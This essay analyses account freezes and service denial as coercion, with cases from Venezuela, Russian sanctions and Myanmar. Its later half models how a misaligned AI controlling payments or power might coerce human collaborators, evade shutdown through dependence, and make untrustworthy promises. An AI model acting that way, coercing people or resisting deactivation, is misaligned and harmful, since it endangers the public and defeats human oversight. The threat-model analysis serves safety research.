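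These men faced the same problem as the Mexican towns that would have preferred the opposition but did not want to move first. They might have been safe if they had all switched, but a man who switched alone could end up in one of Maduro's prisons, where access to an American bank would not help him. The offer also gave nothing to officers who had never wanted to shop, bank or travel in the United States. It is unclear how much the offer mattered even to Figuera, who said he had become disillusioned with the corruption around Maduro.

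After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments sanctioned many of the country's richest businessmen. Two of them strongly condemned the war and were later removed from a sanctions list. Britain sanctioned Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large online bank, in March 2022 and delisted him in July 2023. The EU sanctioned Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of the technology company Yandex, in June 2022. He called the invasion barbaric in August 2023, and the EU delisted him in March 2024.

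Two is very few when the EU's list alone held about 2,000 people and organisations by then. Both men already lived abroad, where the Russian police could not easily reach them. Tinkov had also spoken against the war before Britain sanctioned him, so the sanctions can't explain why he first did so. The sanctions may have given both men a reason to speak more plainly, but neither man helped Ukraine the way an informer helps an army.

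Speaking out could also bring punishment in Russia. Tinkov said that the authorities had threatened to nationalise his bank and that he had to sell his stake for a small fraction of its value. Other businessmen could see this, and they could also see that milder statements didn't help, since Mikhail Fridman and Oleg Deripaska both called for peace in the first days of the war and were still put on the sanctions lists. Neither Britain nor the EU seems to have published a rule about what a person had to say or do to be removed, which made it hard for others to judge whether speaking out was worth the risk.

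### Myanmar's second payment system

When an account is frozen, its owner's best alternative may be the armed rival of whoever froze it. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and its opponents formed a rival administration, the National Unity Government (NUG). Many people sent money to the resistance through ordinary banks and mobile payment apps. The army had accounts closed when it suspected they were being used to fund the resistance, and it jailed donors.

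In 2022, the NUG launched NUGPay, an app with its own digital currency tied to the kyat, the national currency. The next year it opened an online bank. It also sold bonds, largely to supporters abroad, who were beyond the army's reach. People could also move money through informal dealers, avoiding banks that the army could watch.

So the closures helped create a competitor. Each supporter who moved his money to the NUG's system became harder for the army to threaten with another closure. He also stopped appearing in records that might have shown the army whom he was paying, the same kind of information loss that Gohdes describes in Syria's internet shutdowns. An occasional donor who started using a rebel bank also tied himself more closely to the resistance.

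A shopkeeper in a city under army control couldn't openly accept NUGPay, a currency issued by the army's enemy, and soldiers at checkpoints searched people's phones. The army could therefore still punish people for using it, but needed soldiers to do so. The NUG also had armed allies, who held territory where its supporters could use its services more safely. Unarmed dissidents would have found it much harder to make a new currency useful.

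### What a person must do to get the account back

How people respond to a freeze depends partly on what they must do to end it. Suppose a freeze leaves a protester worse off by 3, even with what he can get elsewhere. Going quiet would leave him worse off by 1, in lost self-respect. Turning against his friends would leave him worse off by 4, including the risk that they take revenge. If going quiet is enough to end the freeze, he goes quiet, because 1 is less than 3. He has no reason to change sides.

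If the government lifts the freeze only for people who change sides, the protester will refuse, because changing sides would hurt him more than the freeze does (4 against 3). Going quiet would no longer end the freeze, so he may as well go on protesting. A government that demands collaboration can therefore lose the compliance it would otherwise have had. Canada asked people only to go home, whereas the United States asked Venezuelan generals to turn on their president, and nearly all of the generals it had sanctioned stayed with him.

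If a freeze would leave a protester worse off by 3 but he can replace two-thirds of what he lost elsewhere, he is worse off by only 1, and avoiding the freeze is hardly worth even staying silent. He is then more likely to switch suppliers. The effect on the denier depends on the new supplier. A judge who moves from an American email service to a Swiss one has not taken a side in a war, but a Burmese donor who moves to NUGPay has gone over to the army's enemy.

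Backlash is most likely when people either can't tell what would end the freeze or find the demand outrageous, and don't expect to be hurt for objecting. The Malaysian activists were offered no terms, and the judges would have had to betray their office to comply. All of them could speak openly and find an audience. People who fear arrest may be just as angry but stay quiet, and a government could easily mistake their silence for success.

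Getting someone to change sides seems to take much more than an account freeze. The sanctions gave Figuera, Tinkov and Volozh something to recover, but all three also had their own doubts about the side they left and a safer place to live abroad. An ordinary villager who can't leave would still be within the rebels' reach after his account was restored.

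## If the controller of the services is an AI system

People ran every bank, party and government in the cases so far. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its developers and users did not share, gained influence over payments, electricity or communications. It might still need people to work for it or give it information, and it could cut off or restore their services to get that help.

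No published work seems to apply Kalyvas's theory to an AI system that controls services, so most of what follows about collaboration is inference. The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems and humanity could fight a civil war, perhaps a guerrilla war. He focuses on why the two sides might fail to make a deal and doesn't discuss people who help the AI side. He relies on the bargaining theory of war, which Kikuta and colleagues have combined with Kalyvas's theory, though only for human armed groups. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses the term "AI collaborationists", but applies it even to specialists who make a lot of money by automating other people's jobs, which is much broader than collaboration as defined here.

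In this situation, the human state rules where people live, so anyone who knowingly helps the AI against it is defecting. The AI is like insurgents recruiting in a town the army firmly holds, where Kalyvas expects almost nobody to defect.

### What AI runs in late 2026

Banks are still deciding how much AI systems may do with customers' money. In October 2026, major American banks were finding and deleting outside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that were acting inside customers' accounts without authorisation, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the Royal Bank of Canada blocked customers' personal agents from its online banking the same month. In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible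 for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

*Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. An agent that can use one customer's account can't freeze anyone else's, so the agents that banks deploy themselves matter more here. *Banks Face Agentic AI's Twin Tests* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes AI agents as moving from answering questions to taking action. None of this reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own authority who may have an account.

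There is even less public evidence about power and phone companies, so it is unclear how much AI they use. No one has yet reported an AI that controls services and uses them to recruit people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent the next year. He called these estimates rough and subjective, and they cover many routes to power besides this one.

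### Whether an AI would need people's help

Carlsmith expects a misaligned AI to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human workers. Where it still needed workers, it might pay them, make them promises, persuade them or coerce them. His examples of coercion are physical threats and blackmail, but threatening to cut off someone's money would also count. He adds that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

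Some people might help an AI system without being threatened. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon plan crimes and hire people to carry out parts of them. A person who takes money for one small task may not know or care who wants it done. Others might help because of their convictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that as people grow attached to AI systems, some may want to remove restrictions on these systems for ethical reasons. It also stresses that nobody knows how common such motives are or whether these people could do much.

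AI could also make human help unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer have to worry about strikes, and could eventually replace the allies who helped him take power. The report is mainly about human rulers, but a forum post about it, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, argues that the same threat models largely apply to a takeover by AI.

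Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without a coup. States rely mainly on voluntary compliance to collect taxes and keep order, and they need human officials and police to deal with people who don't comply. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue. In its account, no AI has to seek power, because competition pushes companies and governments to hand one job after another to AI.

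The more an AI could automate, the less collaboration it would need. With enough machines to run the power stations and patrol the streets, it would need only compliance from most people. The patrols would also give it armed backing, since it makes little difference to the people on the street whether patrols are human. Whether denial can replace violence therefore matters mainly at an earlier stage, when an AI has influence over services but still depends on people and has no force of its own.

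### Watching people and punishing them

An AI's clearest advantage over an armed group would be in monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance more pervasive and more accurate. In the made-up district of 10,000 adults described earlier, about 85 percent of the accounts the bank froze belonged to innocent people. If an AI cut the rate of false alarms from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, it would wrongly freeze about 50 accounts instead of 495, and innocent people's share of the frozen accounts would fall to about 36 percent.

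An AI can't find what nobody recorded, however well it analyzes data. An engineer who warns the police in person, for example, leaves no payment record. Even China's police still rely on millions of informants. An AI could read informants' reports much faster than the police can, but it would need people willing to write them. Governments could also use AI to find the people helping the system that controls the services.

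An AI could impose a penalty within seconds of the act it punishes, so the target would have little doubt about the reason. It might also make deadly threats more believable. A power company's staff may refuse to cut off a sick man's heating, and Kulveit and colleagues note more generally that officials use their own judgement when they apply rules. If no employee had to approve the cutoff, the man could no longer count on a refusal.

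Threats also expose whoever makes them, because people have to know about a penalty before it can deter them, and anyone who hears a threat can report it. If each person the AI threatened had a 5 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one of the first 20 would do so is 64 percent, so coercing a whole town would be very hard to hide. Guerrillas have the same problem, but they can keep fighting after the government learns they exist. Carlsmith notes that seeking power becomes harder for an AI once humans have detected it and are trying to stop it.

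### Who controls the switch

Someone who denies a service has to stop others from restoring it. An AI without armed backing would have nobody to keep engineers away from a substation or police out of a data centre. A court could order a bank to reopen an account, and the bank's staff could do it by hand if they still had a way to override the system. Canada's courts took almost two years to rule on the truckers' accounts, but the government had ordered those freezes. The government would presumably move much faster against an AI that had frozen accounts without permission.

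An adaptation of Kalyvas's inequality shows how much it matters whether the authorities can restore what an AI takes away. Suppose an AI offers a man a payment worth 1 for his help, and he counts going to prison as a loss of 20. He accepts if his chance of getting caught is below 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the AI will also take away an account worth 5 when he refuses, the limit rises to 6/21, or about 29 percent. If the authorities can quickly restore four-fifths of that loss, the limit falls to 2/21, or about 10 percent. Governments could therefore weaken the threat considerably by returning people's money, even if they never caught the AI's helpers.

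The best reason to doubt that humans would use the switch is that they might depend too heavily on the AI. Dan Hendrycks, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that AI agents could work their way into power grids and financial systems until people found it hard to deactivate them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that lets an AI manage its supplies. Within six months, officials can hardly override it without disrupting operations. An AI in that position wouldn't need guards, because the people who could turn it off would fear the consequences.

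*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models when humans would punish an AI for stealing. An AI that wants something people own can trade for it or steal it. If it steals, people can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. They will do so only if the theft harms them more than imposing the punishment would. An AI that expects to be punished is better off trading, even if it cares nothing for human welfare.

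Suppose an AI's account freezes do 10 units of harm, but shutting the AI down would stop all payments and do 30 units of harm. People would put up with the freezes. If a manual backup reduced the harm from a shutdown to 5 units, they would turn the AI off, and an AI that could foresee this would have good reason not to freeze the accounts. A backup could therefore deter an AI even if nobody used it.

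Most of the punishments Thompson lists are denials of service. As long as people ran the power stations and data centres, they could probably do more damage to an AI by withholding services than it could do to them. They would also have police to enforce the cutoff.

Carlsmith thinks humans might contain even serious failures, including AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. After a frightening incident, governments might recall products, pass laws or agree on bans. He worries these responses could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from each incident, or if reckless developers gained an advantage by ignoring the risks. An AI that openly cut off a city's power would give governments a very strong reason to act together.

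### Who would protect the AI's helpers

In Kalyvas's theory, an armed group protects its collaborators by controlling the place where they live. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no physical territory. Such an AI might be able to freeze an account in any country, but it would have no village where its collaborators would be safe. Goldstein imagines AI systems raising money for their own police forces, but these would protect other AI systems, not people.

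He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, because armies find it easier to limit a war that has recognisable borders. By Kalyvas's reasoning, if people could live there under the AI's protection, this could have the unwelcome side effect of giving its collaborators a refuge they would otherwise lack.

Still, most of these helpers would face less danger than a villager who informs on guerrillas. A government with working courts would usually imprison them rather than kill them. Some tasks an AI wanted done, such as renting an office or translating a document, might be legal. Goldstein cites research showing that states with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war, and an AI's helpers would presumably have less to fear from the police in those states too. An AI might therefore find people to do small or secret jobs in many places, but it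 would struggle to recruit the police officers and officials it would need to govern openly.

### Whether they could trust its promises

An AI that couldn't protect its helpers might promise to reward them after it had won. Goldstein's argument about shifts in power gives the helpers reason to doubt that promise. Suppose AI systems and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything they are fighting over. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, from fighting, so both do better by agreeing to take half each. If the AI side's chance of winning later rises to 80 percent, it can expect 64 percent from fighting and has a reason to break the deal. Humans who see this coming may decide to fight while their chances are still even.

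A single collaborator would have even less power to enforce a deal. He might ask for a way to turn the AI off if it cheated him. But Goldstein thinks bargains over off-switches are unusually difficult, because an AI that accepts an off-switch immediately becomes less powerful.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional scenario in which two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of people, but less than half, accept the AI systems as a government because they want to ally with a rising power. These supporters win a war against everyone else with the AI systems' help and live comfortably for a while. Once robots can run the economy without the supporters, the AI systems kill them too. The story illustrates the danger of relying on an ally that will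 soon have no use for you, though it is not a forecast.

Thompson is more optimistic. He thinks even an AI too strong for humans to punish would usually leave them something, because people who lose everything stop producing. For example, stealing everything might bring the AI 10 in the first year but only 2 in each later year, while a moderate tax would bring in 6 every year. The AI would then choose the tax if it valued next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects it to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, because they would have more reason to take everything. If people can move to a rival AI, each AI has another reason to take less.

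Thompson also thinks an AI might bind itself to fixed limits, because people produce more when they trust that they can keep some of it. An AI with only one chance to take anything might pay in advance, since it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. Paying a collaborator before he talks would likewise remove his need to trust the AI, but he may then take the money and go to the police. In Thompson's model, people who take an advance deliver what they promised because the AI would otherwise seize whatever they had. It couldn't easily do that to someone under police protection.

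Thompson's optimism depends largely on people remaining useful. He argues that they could remain useful even if an AI did every job better, because the AI would gain more by using its computing power on the hardest problems and leaving simpler work to humans. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will also compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If an AI could get more out of those resources than out of the people who used them, it would have little reason to keep its promises. Neither argument has been tested by its proponents, and Thompson's model is about property, not informing or fighting.

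An AI's growth makes its promises hard to trust, but it could also attract helpers, because civilians in Kalyvas's theory prefer to side with the expected winner. They also want to survive until it wins, however, and the police can arrest them in the meantime. Someone who expects the AI to win whether or not he helps has no reason to risk prison for it, unless he believes it will remember who helped early and treat them better.
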